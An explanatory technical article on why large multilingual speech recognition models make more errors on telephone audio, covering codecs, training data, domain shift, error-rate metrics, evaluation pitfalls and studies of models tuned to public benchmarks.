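# How Large Speech Models Lose Accuracy on Telephone Audio

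## What are telephone audio, large speech models and domain shift?

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) converts recorded speech into text. Since about 2020, developers have increasingly built ASR systems on very large neural networks that learn from tens of thousands to millions of hours of audio, often in a hundred languages or more. The best known include XLS-R, MMS and Omnilingual ASR, all from teams led by Meta, and OpenAI's Whisper. Their training audio comes mostly from parliamentary recordings, audiobooks, Bible readings and the web. Telephone calls make up a very small share of it wherever anyone has published a count.

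Banks, clinics, call centres and emergency lines want transcripts of their calls, but large speech models make many more errors on calls than on clean recordings. Part of the cause is that the telephone removes much of the speech signal before a model receives it. The rest comes from how people talk on the telephone, their surroundings and their dialect. Domain shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

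### One sentence through a call

When a caller says "Please send the form to Fifth Street," the microphone turns the changes in air pressure into a voltage that rises and falls in the same pattern. On a classic telephone line, a band-pass filter then keeps only the frequencies from roughly 300 to 3,400 Hz. Vowels stay clear because the resonances that distinguish them lie mostly inside that band. The "s" in "send" is less clear because much of its energy is above 3,400 Hz. Without that energy, "s" and "f" sound alike, which is one reason people spell out their surnames on the telephone.

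Next the network samples the voltage by measuring it 8,000 times a second. Capturing a wave requires at least two measurements per cycle, one for the crest and one for the trough, so the highest frequency that can be represented is half the sampling rate. This limit, called the Nyquist frequency, is 4,000 Hz here. The filter has to remove higher tones before sampling because they would otherwise appear in the recording as false lower tones. At 8,000 samples a second, for example, a 5,000 Hz tone produces the same numbers as a 3,000 Hz tone (8,000 minus 5,000). Later software can only estimate what was above 4,000 Hz. Engineers call audio sampled at 8 kHz narrowband. Wideband audio, sampled at 16 kHz, can carry frequencies up to 8,000 Hz.

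A codec then compresses the speech for transmission and rebuilds it at the other end. The oldest codec still in wide use is G.711, an International Telecommunication Union (ITU) standard from 1972. A later version, ITU's *Pulse code modulation (PCM) of voice frequencies* (1988), specifies 8,000 samples a second at eight bits each, or 64,000 bits a second.

Eight bits allow only 256 levels, and it matters a great deal how a codec spaces them. G.711 spaces them logarithmically, close together for quiet sounds and far apart for loud ones. In the version that North America and Japan use, called µ-law, the spacing closely follows the curve

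$$F(x)=\operatorname{sgn}(x)\,\frac{\ln(1+\mu|x|)}{\ln(1+\mu)},\qquad \mu=255,$$

where x is the sample on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose a quiet sample has 1% of the maximum height. With 256 evenly spaced levels, neighbouring levels lie about 0.0078 apart, so rounding can shift the sample by 0.0039, or 39% of its own size. On the µ-law curve the levels around that sample lie about thirteen times closer together, and the error shrinks to some 3%. Loud samples pay for this with levels more than five times as coarse as even spacing would give, but there the error still stays near 2%. Close to silence the resolution is about what 13 or 14 evenly spaced bits would offer. That fits the codec's input, which according to GlobalSpec's *Computer Telephony Encyclopedia* consists of 13-bit samples for A-law, the version common elsewhere, and 14-bit samples for µ-law.

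"8-bit audio" can use evenly spaced amplitude levels or, as in G.711, unevenly spaced ones. In *Factors affecting ASR performance*, Basu, Pavan K J and colleagues (2026) reduced Hindi recordings to eight bits with evenly spaced levels. Recognition errors rose sharply, but that result does not carry over to G.711.

Mobile networks do not have the capacity to give each caller 64,000 bits a second, so their codecs mostly process speech in short frames, typically of 20 milliseconds, rather than coding each sample separately. For each frame, they transmit the settings of a filter that imitates the vocal tract and a compact description of the buzz or noise that drives the filter. The receiving end uses this information to synthesise a close imitation of the caller's voice, which engineers tuned for human ears.

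| Codec | Sampling rate | Bits per second | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| G.711 | 8 kHz | 64,000 | Codes each sample separately; landlines and many office systems |
| GSM Full Rate | 8 kHz | 13,000 | The first codec of second-generation mobile telephony |
| AMR-NB | 8 kHz | 4,750 to 12,200 | Narrowband mobile codec that adapts its rate to the radio link |
| AMR-WB | 16 kHz | 6,600 to 23,850 | Its wideband successor, about 50 to 7,000 Hz, sold as "HD voice" |
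| Opus | 8 to 48 kHz | about 6,000 to 510,000 | Open internet codec, common in browser and app calls |

A call may pass through more than one of these, and the narrowest one limits the bandwidth of the whole call. For example, a call from a wideband phone to an old landline is narrowband.

Most networks now send the coded speech in packets, each commonly holding 20 milliseconds. When a packet arrives late or not at all, the receiver fills the gap, usually by repeating the last good stretch of sound and fading it out. Nobody notices this in a long vowel, but the burst of the "t" in "to" lasts only a few hundredths of a second, so losing one or two packets can remove it completely.

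The telephone recording therefore has 8,000 samples per second, but the speech model is designed for 16,000. Software upsamples the recording by computing a new sample between each pair of old ones. This doubles the file's size but leaves the upper half of its frequency range empty. Basu and colleagues simulate this process for GSM by downsampling clean audio to 8 kHz, encoding and decoding it, and upsampling it to 16 kHz.

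### How wav2vec 2.0 learns from audio

XLS-R, MMS and Omnilingual ASR all build on a method that Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced in *wav2vec 2.0*. It begins with self-supervised pre-training, in which the network learns from audio without transcripts by predicting hidden parts of the signal. Transcribing audio is expensive, so training without transcripts makes far more data usable.

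The raw waveform first enters a convolutional feature encoder, which has seven layers of small learned filters that slide along the samples. The first layer moves five samples at a time and the other six each move two steps at a time, so the encoder outputs one vector for every 5 × 2⁶ = 320 samples. At 16 kHz, that is one vector every 20 milliseconds, each covering 25 milliseconds of audio. Because the step and window sizes are fixed in samples, narrowband audio must be upsampled first. Without upsampling, it would resemble speech played at double speed and an octave too high.

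The training procedure then picks 6.5% of all time steps at random and masks ten consecutive vectors starting at each, replacing every masked vector with the same learned one. Because the spans can overlap, about 49% of the time steps end up masked. The resulting gaps average 299 milliseconds, which is longer than most speech sounds and about as long as a short word.

Before the masking, a separate module makes a simplified copy of each vector as the answer key. The module has two codebooks, which are lists of 320 learned entries, and picks the best-fitting entry from each, allowing 102,400 combinations. This quantisation is meant to turn continuous sound into something closer to a finite set of speech units.

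The masked sequence goes into a Transformer, a network in which every position can draw on information from every other. For each gap it produces a vector c, computed from the speech on either side. The network has to recognise the true quantised unit q among 101 candidates, of which the other 100 are distractors drawn from other masked steps of the same recording. The quantity that training minimises is

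$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t,q_t)/\kappa)}{\sum_{\tilde q\in Q_t}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t,\tilde q)/\kappa)},$$

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, Q is the set of candidates and κ, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss punishes near misses. A second, smaller term pushes the network to use all the codebook entries rather than a favoured few.

Because the distractors come from the same recording, they share the target's speaker, room and telephone line. The network cannot identify the target from the channel alone and has to use the speech around the gap. But its filters and codebooks still depend on the training audio. If nearly all of that audio reaches up to 8,000 Hz, training does little to teach the network to tell "s" from "f" without the frequencies above 4,000 Hz.

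After pre-training, the network has useful internal representations of speech but no way to write anything down. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on transcribed speech, supplies that. Baevski and colleagues put a single new layer on top of the Transformer, which gives each 20-millisecond step a probability for every letter, and trained it with connectionist temporal classification (CTC). CTC solves a bookkeeping problem: a transcript gives the letters but not the moment at which each one occurs. It adds an extra "blank" label and a rule for reading the result, namely to merge repeated labels and then delete the blanks. With "–" for the blank, both "tt–ooo" and "t––o–" read as "to". The training objective adds up the probability of every frame-by-frame labelling π that reads as the correct transcript y:

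$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_{\pi\,\to\,y}\;\prod_{t}p(\pi_t\mid x).$$

A recogniser of this sort, called a CTC model, ties each letter it outputs to a particular stretch of sound and has no separate component for generating text.

The method needs very few transcripts. Baevski and colleagues trained a model on 53,200 hours of untranscribed audio and ten minutes of transcribed speech. With the help of a language model, it got 4.8% of words wrong on the clean part of LibriSpeech, a standard English test set. The untranscribed audio, the ten minutes and the test all came from volunteers reading audiobooks, so the result doesn't measure accuracy on telephone calls.

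### The larger models, and how much telephone speech they contain

*XLS-R* (Babu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) scaled the same method up to as many as 2 billion adjustable parameters and 436,000 hours of audio in 128 languages. Of those hours, 372,000 are speech from the European Parliament, about 50,000 are audiobooks, 7,000 are sentences read aloud by volunteers and 6,600 are YouTube clips. The remaining thousand or so are telephone conversations in 17 African and Asian languages, taken from BABEL, a corpus from a programme of the American research agency IARPA.

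XLS-R therefore learned from noisy speech as well as clean speech. BABEL is spontaneous, noisy speech recorded over real telephones. It makes up only 0.2% of the hours, but Babu and colleagues sampled each corpus in proportion to the square root of its size, so small corpora came up more often than their size alone would suggest. Under that rule, BABEL's share of the audio the network processed works out at about 3%, and the share of parliamentary speech falls from 85% to just under 60%. The extra exposure to BABEL comes from repeating the same calls, so it adds no new callers or telephone lines.

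The language of a call also matters. XLS-R was pre-trained on almost 24,000 hours of French, but none of the listed telephone speech was French. A call in Tagalog or Swahili therefore resembles some of the pre-training data, while a French call combines a language and a channel that appeared there only separately.

The same thousand hours of BABEL audio are also in the pre-training data of other models. *mSLAM* (2022), which was pre-trained on speech and text together, includes them in its 429,000 hours of audio. Massively Multilingual Speech (MMS), introduced by Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues in *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (2023), includes them in its 491,000 hours across 1,406 languages. Most of the added languages come from recordings of the New Testament. With the same square-root balancing, BABEL's share of MMS pre-training drops to roughly 2.5%.

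MMS also shows why pre-training and fine-tuning need to be described separately. A network may well have been pre-trained on telephone calls and then fine-tuned to transcribe speech using recordings of people reading scripture in a quiet room. The transcribed data that Pratap and colleagues assembled for fine-tuning consist of 44,700 hours of Bible reading in 1,107 languages, nearly always with a single speaker, often a man. For 38% of the languages, the only recordings available had background music. They also fine-tuned versions of MMS on other transcribed corpora.

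*Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) scaled this approach furthest, with up to 7 billion parameters in the pre-trained network, 4.3 million hours of audio and more than 1,600 languages. It comes in two forms. One is a CTC model, and the other feeds the speech vectors to a Transformer decoder, a component also used in large language models, which writes the transcript one character at a time. The transcribed data include the 17 BABEL language packs, so telephone speech was part of the fine-tuning as well. In pre-training, BABEL's thousand hours would make up about 0.02% of the total. Much of the rest came from a large internal collection, which may contain more telephone speech.

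In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) skipped the self-supervised stage and trained Whisper directly on 680,000 hours of audio posted online with transcripts, including 117,000 hours in 96 languages other than English. They resampled the audio to 16 kHz and converted it into a spectrogram, which shows how much energy each of 80 frequency bands holds over time. In an upsampled telephone call, the bands above 4,000 Hz (18 to 20 of them, depending on the version of the pitch scale) hold essentially no energy. An encoder reads the spectrogram in 30-second pieces, and a decoder writes the text token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), using both the sound and the text it has already produced. This makes the transcripts fluent, but it can also lead to hallucination, which is fluent text that corresponds to nothing in the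 audio.

Radford and colleagues wanted Whisper to work without fine-tuning, and many people use it that way. An untouched model is one used as released, with no training on the target data; the usual term is zero-shot. Outsiders don't know how many telephone calls Whisper learned from. The filters that Radford and colleagues describe sort the data by language and transcript quality, and Jurafsky and Martin (2026) note in *Speech and Language Processing* that OpenAI released the models but not the training data.

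| Model | Audio in pre-training | Telephone speech in it |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 960 or 53,200 hours, English audiobooks | None |
| XLS-R | 436,000 hours, 128 languages | About 1,000 hours (BABEL) |
| mSLAM | 429,000 hours, 51 languages | About 1,000 hours (BABEL) |
| MMS | 491,000 hours, 1,406 languages | About 1,000 hours (BABEL) |
| Omnilingual ASR | 4.3 million hours, over 1,600 languages | BABEL, plus an unknown amount in internal data |
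| Whisper | 680,000 hours, transcribed, 97 languages | Unknown |

Telephone speech need not be scarce in training data. In *Robust wav2vec 2.0*, Hsu, Sriram and colleagues (2021) added some 2,300 hours of American telephone conversations to about 60,000 hours of audiobooks to train one English model. That is more than twice as much telephone speech as BABEL supplied to any of the multilingual models.

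### What domain shift means

In statistical terms, a speech model learns from pairs of a recording x and its text y, drawn from some distribution P(x, y). Domain shift means that the pairs it meets later come from a different one. The distribution factors into two parts,

$$P(x,y)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y),$$

the first for what people say and the second for how it sounds when they say it. A telephone call can change either.

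Hsu and colleagues define domains more practically, counting two datasets as one domain if the same process produced them. They call training data in-domain only relative to a particular test. Audiobooks, for example, are in-domain for a test on audiobooks but not for one on calls. In-domain data for a bank's helpline would be earlier calls to that helpline.

This definition is easy to apply, but it combines several differences, four of which are useful to separate for telephone speech: channel, noise, speaking style and content, and dialect. The channel is everything the speech passes through between the speaker's mouth and the file, including the microphone, the filter, the codec and a network that can lose packets. Noise is any other sound the microphone picks up, such as traffic, a television or a second person talking over the first. Speaking style and content differ because people in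 conversation hesitate, restart and swallow syllables, and callers recite names, addresses and account numbers that rarely occur in a parliamentary speech. Dialect changes how words are pronounced and sometimes which words are used. Channel, noise and dialect mainly alter how a given text sounds, while style and content also alter the text itself.

Jurafsky and Martin describe much the same dimensions for speech recognition in general, and their rough error figures from around 2023 and 2024 show how easily the effect of one can be mistaken for the effect of another. Good systems got 1.4% of words wrong on clean English audiobooks and 11% on CALLHOME, a set of telephone conversations mostly between relatives and close friends. The figure was also 11% on the AMI corpus, which consists of business meetings recorded without a telephone. The systems and the speakers differ, so the match proves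 little by itself, but it suggests that a good part of the errors on calls come from people talking to each other and would remain even on a perfect line.

### Word error rate and character error rate

All of those percentages are word error rates. To compute one, a program lines up the model's output with a reference transcript made by a person and finds the smallest number of changes that turns one into the other. The word error rate (WER) is

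$$\mathrm{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N},$$

where S counts substituted words, D deleted words, I inserted words, and N the words in the reference.

Suppose the caller's sentence comes out like this:

| | |
|---|---|
| Reference | please send the form to fifth street |
| Output | please send form to sixth street now |

The model dropped "the", changed "fifth" to "sixth" and added "now". These three errors against seven reference words give a WER of 43%. The character error rate (CER) applies the same formula to characters. The reference has 36 characters, including spaces. Dropping "the" and its space makes four errors, changing "fifth" to "sixth" makes two, and adding "now" and its space makes four, so the CER is 10/36, or 28%. CER is usually lower than WER because many of the letters in a wrong word are often correct. Researchers prefer CER for languages such as Mandarin, which are written without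 spaces between words, and the papers on MMS and Omnilingual ASR use it to compare large numbers of languages.

WER can exceed 100% because the formula divides by the length of the reference, not the output. If a caller says only "yes" and the model outputs "thank you for watching", the one substitution and three insertions are divided by one reference word, giving a WER of 400%. Neither measure weights errors by how much they change the meaning. In the example above, the missing "the" and the wrong street number each count as one word error, although only the wrong street number sends the form to the wrong address.

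## How is the loss of accuracy measured?

The loss of accuracy is a model's error rate on telephone speech minus its error rate on clean speech, so it depends as much on the clean recordings as on the calls. In a paired test, researchers pass clean recordings through a simulated telephone line and have the model transcribe both versions. Alternatively, they compare the model's error rates on a collection of clean speech and a separate collection of real calls.

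### Paired tests and comparisons between corpora

A paired test holds the speakers, the words and the reference transcripts fixed. If T stands for the simulated line, the loss is

$$\Delta=\mathrm{WER}\big(T(x),y\big)-\mathrm{WER}(x,y),$$

computed over the same recordings x and transcripts y, so nothing but T can have caused it. The weakness is that somebody had to design T. Marilign, Molero and colleagues (2026), in *TeleASR-Amharic*, wanted to test recognisers of Amharic, a major Ethiopian language, on customer-service calls to Ethio Telecom. They could not release the real calls, which contain names, phone numbers and payment details. Instead they recorded scripted dialogues in a studio and degraded them with simulations modelled on the real recordings. Telecommunications experts judged whether the results sounded right, but the team had no public recordings of real calls to check them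 against, and it warns that the simulations may miss the artefacts of real mobile codecs.

Telephone audio simulated from studio recordings also doesn't capture how speakers react to a bad line. They raise their voices, slow down and repeat themselves.

Real calls contain noise, but comparing corpora changes many other things at the same time. For *Vimarsha*, Bhogale, Anand and colleagues (2026) built a 100-hour test set for 22 Indian languages. One part consists of recordings of speakers they recruited, and the other of clips from online videos. Amazon's commercial recogniser, AWS Transcribe, got 12.2% of words wrong on the recruited speakers and 36.8% on the videos. The videos are much noisier, with an average signal-to-noise ratio (SNR, the level of speech relative to noise) of 10.8 decibels, against 38.7 for the recruited speakers. But the speakers, topics and microphones also differ,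 and the team chose the video clips for difficulty, keeping those where three recognisers disagreed about the words or a sound classifier detected noise, laughter or other non-speech sounds. Selecting clips on which recognisers disagree raises the error rate whatever the cause of the disagreement, so the 24.6-point difference cannot be attributed to noise alone.

The same problem affects telephone speech in the recruited part, whose speakers read sentences aloud, answered prompts and held conversations. The team collected the conversations over an 8 kHz telephone channel. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 22% of words wrong on the read sentences and nearly 39% on the conversations. That 17-point gap reflects both the telephone channel and the way people speak in conversation, and more recordings of the same kind would not separate the two effects.

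The length of the recordings can also affect measured accuracy. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) evaluates long recordings separately because some models cut them into chunks, which can change the quality of the transcript. Comparing ten-second clean clips with whole calls would therefore mix the effect of chunking with the effect of telephone audio.

Recording the same speech with two microphones at once avoids the need for simulated audio or different speakers. The AMI corpus contains business meetings recorded with a headset microphone on each participant and distant microphones in the room. Huang, Maciejewski and colleagues (2026), in *CSPB*, used these recordings to compare two self-supervised models, HuBERT Base and WavLM Base+. They left each pre-trained network unchanged and trained a small CTC recogniser on top of it.

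| Recording of the same meetings | HuBERT Base | WavLM Base+ |
|---|---|---|
| Each speaker's own headset | 32.2% | 22.4% |
| All headsets mixed into one track | 47.4% | 34.8% |
| One distant microphone | 65.4% | 49.3% |

When the headset recordings are mixed, which adds the other speakers but no distance, HuBERT loses 15.2 points. It loses another 18.0 points on the distant microphone's recording, which adds echo and room noise. An equivalent test for telephone speech would record callers at the mouthpiece and again at the far end of the line. This would take more work than a simulation and require consent from everyone on the call.

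### Absolute and relative loss

The meeting recordings also show that the choice between absolute and relative loss can reverse a conclusion. Absolute loss is the difference between two error rates in percentage points, and relative loss is that difference divided by the clean error rate. From headset to distant microphone, HuBERT's error rate rises by 33.2 points and WavLM's by 26.9, so WavLM looks more robust, as Huang and colleagues describe it. In relative terms, HuBERT looks more robust, because its error rate rises by 103% and WavLM's by 120%.

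The rise in error rate from clean to telephone audio can correctly be given in relative or absolute terms. The relative figure is large when the error rate on clean audio is small. A rise from 2% to 6% is 200%, while a rise from 40% to 60% is only 50%, although the user of the second system has to correct five times as many additional errors. The absolute figure doesn't account for a model with few errors on clean audio having more correct words to lose. Neither figure is of much use without the clean error rate.

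In the abstract of TeleASR-Amharic, Marilign and colleagues report that the best model's WER rises from 0.23 to 0.79 under severe telephone degradation, a relative increase of 243%. The 0.23 was measured on WAXAL, a collection of read speech, and the 0.79 on the team's own studio dialogues after they had passed through a simulated second-generation mobile line. The increase therefore combines the effect of different speech with the effect of the telephone line. The team also scored the same model, Ethio-ASR-Amharic, on the undegraded studio dialogues, so the two effects can be separated.

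| Test | WER | Added points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read speech (WAXAL), undegraded | 23.25% | | |
| Studio dialogues, undegraded | 40.57% | 17.32 | 74% |
| The same studio dialogues, simulated 2G line | 79.36% | 38.79 | 96% |
| From the first test to the last | | 56.11 | 241% |

The 243% increase in the abstract is calculated from rounded error rates and corresponds to a rise of 56 percentage points. About 17 of those points come from changing the test set and about 39 from the telephone line. The paired result is therefore a rise of 96%, which Marilign and colleagues also give in the body of their paper. This is still a severe loss, since the model goes from getting two words in five wrong to getting four in five wrong.

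Several things could explain the 17-point difference. The studio dialogues are customer-service conversations with numbers, names and telecom vocabulary, and they have only eight speakers. Marilign and colleagues also describe WAXAL as in-domain for this model, so the 23% was a favourable starting point.

The line's share of the increase depends on how it is measured. In points, the line accounts for 69% of the increase. Relative rises multiply, so the overall factor is 1.745 × 1.956 = 3.41, and the line accounts for 55% of the logarithm of that factor. The split could also depend on the order of the steps. If the team had sent the WAXAL recordings through the simulated line, the line might have added more or less than 39 points, because a model is more likely to miss a word over the line if it barely recognises that word in clean audio.

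### Effective robustness

A comparison between models has an additional difficulty. If one model makes fewer errors than another on calls, it may cope better with telephones, or it may simply be better at everything. Effective robustness is meant to separate these. Researchers score many models on a reference set and on new data and fit a curve β that predicts the second error rate from the first. A model's effective robustness is then

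$$\rho=\beta(E_{\text{ref}})-E_{\text{new}},$$

the number of points by which it does better on the new data than its reference score would predict. The simplest version needs no curve: find two models with the same reference error and compare them on the new data.

On Amharic read speech from WAXAL, Ethio-ASR-Amharic and a multilingual model from the same family have error rates of 23.25% and 23.82%. A buyer who saw only these results would have no reason to prefer either model. On dialogues over a simulated 2G line, however, their error rates are 79.36% and 92.13%. The line may not account for all of this 13-point gap, because the dialogues also differ from WAXAL in content and speakers.

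Equal reference scores can also have different causes. Radford and colleagues point out that a person transcribing LibriSpeech, the audiobook test set, has usually had no training on it, whereas most models tested on it have. The person's score measures how well they handle unfamiliar material, while the model's measures how well it learned that material. Radford and colleagues found that models trained on LibriSpeech match or beat a human there but make roughly twice as many errors on other datasets. The fairest reference set is therefore one that none of the compared models trained on, which is hard to check when developers do not publish their training data.

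### Formatting and spelling

Suppose a model recognizes every word of the example sentence and writes "Please send the form to 5th St." If the reference is "please send the form to fifth street", a naive comparison counts three of the seven words as wrong. The WER is then 43%, the same as for the transcript with the wrong address.

Text normalisation is meant to prevent this. Before scoring, a program converts both transcripts to one format, for example by removing capitals and punctuation and expanding abbreviations. Radford and colleagues found that their normaliser cut WER by up to 50% on several datasets, usually because the reference transcripts had a quirk such as a space inside contractions. They built it by looking for harmless differences that were counted as Whisper's errors, and they warn that it may suit Whisper's style better than other models' styles. Hugging Face, a platform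 for sharing AI models, runs a public ranking of speech models called the Open ASR Leaderboard. The ranking now uses a normaliser based on Whisper's, according to Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026).

Transcribers of telephone conversations often write down hesitations and false starts, which read speech rarely contains. A model that leaves out every "um" is therefore scored with deletion errors on the calls but not on the clean set. Unless the normaliser removes such words, part of the measured loss comes from a difference in transcription style.

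Some languages have so many acceptable spellings that rules of this kind cannot cover them. Indian languages, for example, have no settled spelling for many words borrowed from English, and writers may join or split compounds. Bhogale, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages*, had experienced transcribers correct the output of a fine-tuned Canary model, leaving any valid spelling as it was. The corrected transcripts differed from the original human ones by 20.4% WER on average across 22 languages, even though people had approved both. The differences came from spelling, mistakes in the original transcripts, and ambiguous audio.

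Their remedy, orthographically informed WER (OIWER), replaces each reference word with a set of acceptable forms. In English, the end of the example sentence would become "to [fifth, 5th] [street, st]". A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sees the whole transcript and proposes the variants, and native speakers add missing ones and delete wrong ones. Checking takes 1.2 minutes per utterance, half the time of transcribing it afresh. The scoring program then searches for the combination of variants that needs the fewest edits:

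$$\text{errors}=\min_{v\in V_1\times\cdots\times V_L} d(v,\hat y),$$

where V₁ to V_L are the sets of variants, ŷ is the model's output and d counts substitutions, deletions and insertions as before. Because a variant may cover several words, "passbook" and "pass book" can both count as correct.

Canary's scores were an average of 6.3 points lower on OIWER than on ordinary WER. Averaged over the tested models, the drop was 14.4 points in Tamil and 13.9 in Malayalam, but only about 5 in Gujarati and Marathi, where spelling is more standardised. Gemini trailed Canary by 18.1 points on ordinary WER but by 11.5 on OIWER. In Tamil the gap shrank from 17.4 points to 4.3, because much of Gemini's apparent weakness there was a different choice of spelling.

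OIWER was still 6.9 points above the error rate that transcribers perceived, a gap that Bhogale and colleagues attribute to ambiguous audio. The perceived rate may be somewhat low, because people editing a finished transcript tend to accept doubtful words that they would not have written themselves. For Vimarsha, the team instead collects variants from the outputs of several recognisers, because a language model can produce spellings that nobody uses. Annotators check these variants too, but the method could favour the recognisers that supplied them.

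Penalties for valid spellings distort relative losses more than absolute ones. Suppose a model has a WER of 20% on clean speech and 40% on calls, and 6 points of each come from valid spellings counted as errors. Without those penalties, the rates are 14% and 34%. The absolute loss is 20 points either way, but the relative rise is 143% instead of 100%.

### Loops, averages and confidence intervals

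A model with a text-generating decoder sometimes gets stuck and repeats a phrase until it reaches its output limit. Because WER and CER have no upper bound, one such clip can outweigh many good ones. In *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text*, Zolkepli (2026) scored 28 untouched models on 1,250 clips in 50 low-resource languages and capped the errors in each clip at the length of its reference, so that a clip with looping output counts as one complete failure.

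| Untouched model | CER, capped | CER, uncapped | Clips ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omnilingual ASR, CTC, 1B | 28.5% | 28.8% | 0 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 50.3% | 59.5% | 101 |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 54.6% | 89.7% | 154 |
| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | 60.9% | 61.5% | 1 |

The cap barely affects the CTC model, which has no decoder to get stuck. It changes Whisper large-v3-turbo's score by 35 points, which moves the model from far behind Qwen3-ASR to ahead of it. The capped score is better for judging how much speech a model recognises, but someone who has to read the transcripts or pays for every generated word has reason to look at the uncapped score as well. Capping also hides the difference between a model that gets a caller's "yes" wrong and one that writes four invented words in its place.

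Researchers must also choose how to combine results across languages. If a model gets 10% of 9,000 French words wrong and 50% of 1,000 Swahili words wrong, pooling all the words gives a WER of 14%, while averaging the two languages' error rates gives 30%. Researchers who compare many languages usually prefer the second method, called a macro-average, because pooling makes the score depend on how much audio they collected in each language.

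A macro-average still depends on which languages and recording conditions it includes. In Zolkepli's test, MMS has an average CER of 14.7% on the 26 languages for which it has a dedicated output layer and 30.6% on all 50. Likewise, a commercial service that offers ten languages may have a better average than one that offers 22 simply because it leaves out the hard ones. The TeleASR-Amharic averages weight eight recording conditions equally, although nobody knows how often each occurs on Ethio Telecom's network.

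All of these scores come from a sample of speakers, and another sample would give different ones. The usual way to estimate this uncertainty is the bootstrap. A program draws a new sample from the old one at random, with repetition, recomputes the score, and does this thousands of times. The range that holds the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. One person's recordings share a voice, an accent and often a microphone, so a hundred clips from one speaker contain much less information than one clip each from a hundred speakers. Zolkepli therefore resamples speakers rather than clips within each language.

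A standard formula shows how large the effect can be. With n clips, m clips per speaker and a correlation r between the errors in one speaker's clips, the effective number of independent clips is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}.$$

TeleASR-Amharic has 15,965 utterances from eight speakers, or about 2,000 each. If r, the correlation between utterances from the same speaker, were only 0.05, they would give about as much information as 160 independent utterances. With so few speakers, even a bootstrap over speakers is unreliable, because it can only resample those eight.

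This problem is smaller in paired tests. If the program draws each speaker's clean and degraded recordings together and recomputes the difference each time, a speaker who is hard to understand raises both error rates, and the effect largely cancels out. The interval for the 39-point difference due to the line should therefore be narrower than the interval for either error rate alone. The 17-point difference between WAXAL and the studio recordings is not paired, so speaker effects do not cancel out in the same way.

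Researchers sample languages as well as speakers. Zolkepli calculated his intervals with the 50 languages fixed. When he resampled the languages too, 27 of the 210 pairs of models in the main ranking could change places.

### Grading calls without a clean copy

Real calls vary from clear to barely intelligible, and a single average WER does not show this variation. Researchers can sort calls by signal quality and compute the WER for each group, but the usual measures of quality compare a recording with a clean original, which a real call does not have.

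One such measure is the scale-invariant signal-to-distortion ratio (SI-SDR). It treats the recording ŝ as a scaled copy of the clean signal s plus an error, and compares their energies in decibels:

$$\text{SI-SDR}=10\log_{10}\frac{\lVert\alpha s\rVert^2}{\lVert\alpha s-\hat s\rVert^2},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\langle\hat s,s\rangle}{\lVert s\rVert^2}.$$

The factor α adjusts for volume, so turning a recording up or down does not change its score. For real calls, researchers use a neural network that estimates the score from the recording alone, trained on artificial mixtures whose true score is known. DNSMOS, a network from Microsoft, instead predicts how human listeners would rate a clip on a scale from 1 to 5. A later version gives separate ratings for the speech, the background and the overall impression.

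Neither SI-SDR nor DNSMOS estimates how many words a recogniser will get wrong. SI-SDR is based on energy, and the sounds that distinguish words often have little of it. If a telephone filter removes everything above 3,400 Hz, and that part held 1% of the energy, the SI-SDR is still about 20 decibels. That looks like a good recording, although "s" and "f" have become hard to tell apart. Losing a packet that contained the burst of a "t" would lower the score even less. DNSMOS has almost the opposite problem. Listeners may dislike the muffled sound of an old telephone line but still understand every word, and a network trained on their ratings will tend to give it a low score too.

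Models also react differently to the same sound. In clips with a ringing telephone, Bhogale and colleagues found error rates of 80% to 89% for Saaras, an Indian commercial recogniser, and 22% to 28% for others. No single quality score for a clip could predict both. Signal quality also doesn't cover dialect, speaking rate or unusual names. If callers in rural areas have both weaker reception and a regional dialect, the calls with the lowest scores will have more errors for both reasons. Grading by quality helps find the calls on which a system fails, but it still compares different speakers, so it cannot isolate a cause the way a paired test can.

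### Models tuned to public benchmarks

The clean error rate, treated so far as a fixed point, may not be a reliable baseline for some models. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (August 2026), Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues at the voice-AI company Hume AI tested whether models do well on public test sets partly because they recognise the test. They examined 11 openly available models, mainly on LibriSpeech and the English part of VoxPopuli, which consists of European Parliament recordings.

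The main test used by Lebryk and colleagues relies on mistakes in the reference transcripts. Where the reference is wrong, a model that transcribes what was actually said should produce different text. To find these mistakes, they looked for places where four accurate models all differed from the reference in the same way. They found 1,113 corrections, affecting about 3% of all words, in 745 clips (40% of the total). Where human corrections existed, 93% of the automatic ones matched them.

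The six models with the lowest error rates on VoxPopuli, between 5.4% and 5.8%, reproduced 18% to 30% of the mistakes in the reference transcripts. The models with error rates of 6.5% or more reproduced at most 10%, and Whisper large-v3 reproduced 2%. *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, a summary for general readers by Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird, gives the example of a speaker who mentions one thousand six hundred amendments. The reference transcript has "more than 1 amendments", and four of the 11 models made the same mistake.

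Two further tests support the same conclusion. When Lebryk and colleagues silenced a number in a LibriSpeech recording, some models still wrote the correct number, in up to about 40% of cases. LibriSpeech also follows the books in spelling "anyone" sometimes as one word and sometimes as two. Eight of the 11 models matched each spelling more than half the time, which a model that always used one form or picked at random could not do.

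A harmless explanation is that the models learned the house style of parliamentary transcripts, which often drop an opening "thank you". To check this, the team collected new Parliament recordings from June 2026, after all the models had finished training. Cohere Transcribe, the model with the highest rate, reproduced 30% of mistakes on the earlier recordings and 12% on the new ones. Phi-4 stayed at 19%, so house style may explain its behaviour. Several of the more faithful models got worse. On the new recordings, all 11 models had rates between 7% and 19%, which removed most of the difference between the two groups.

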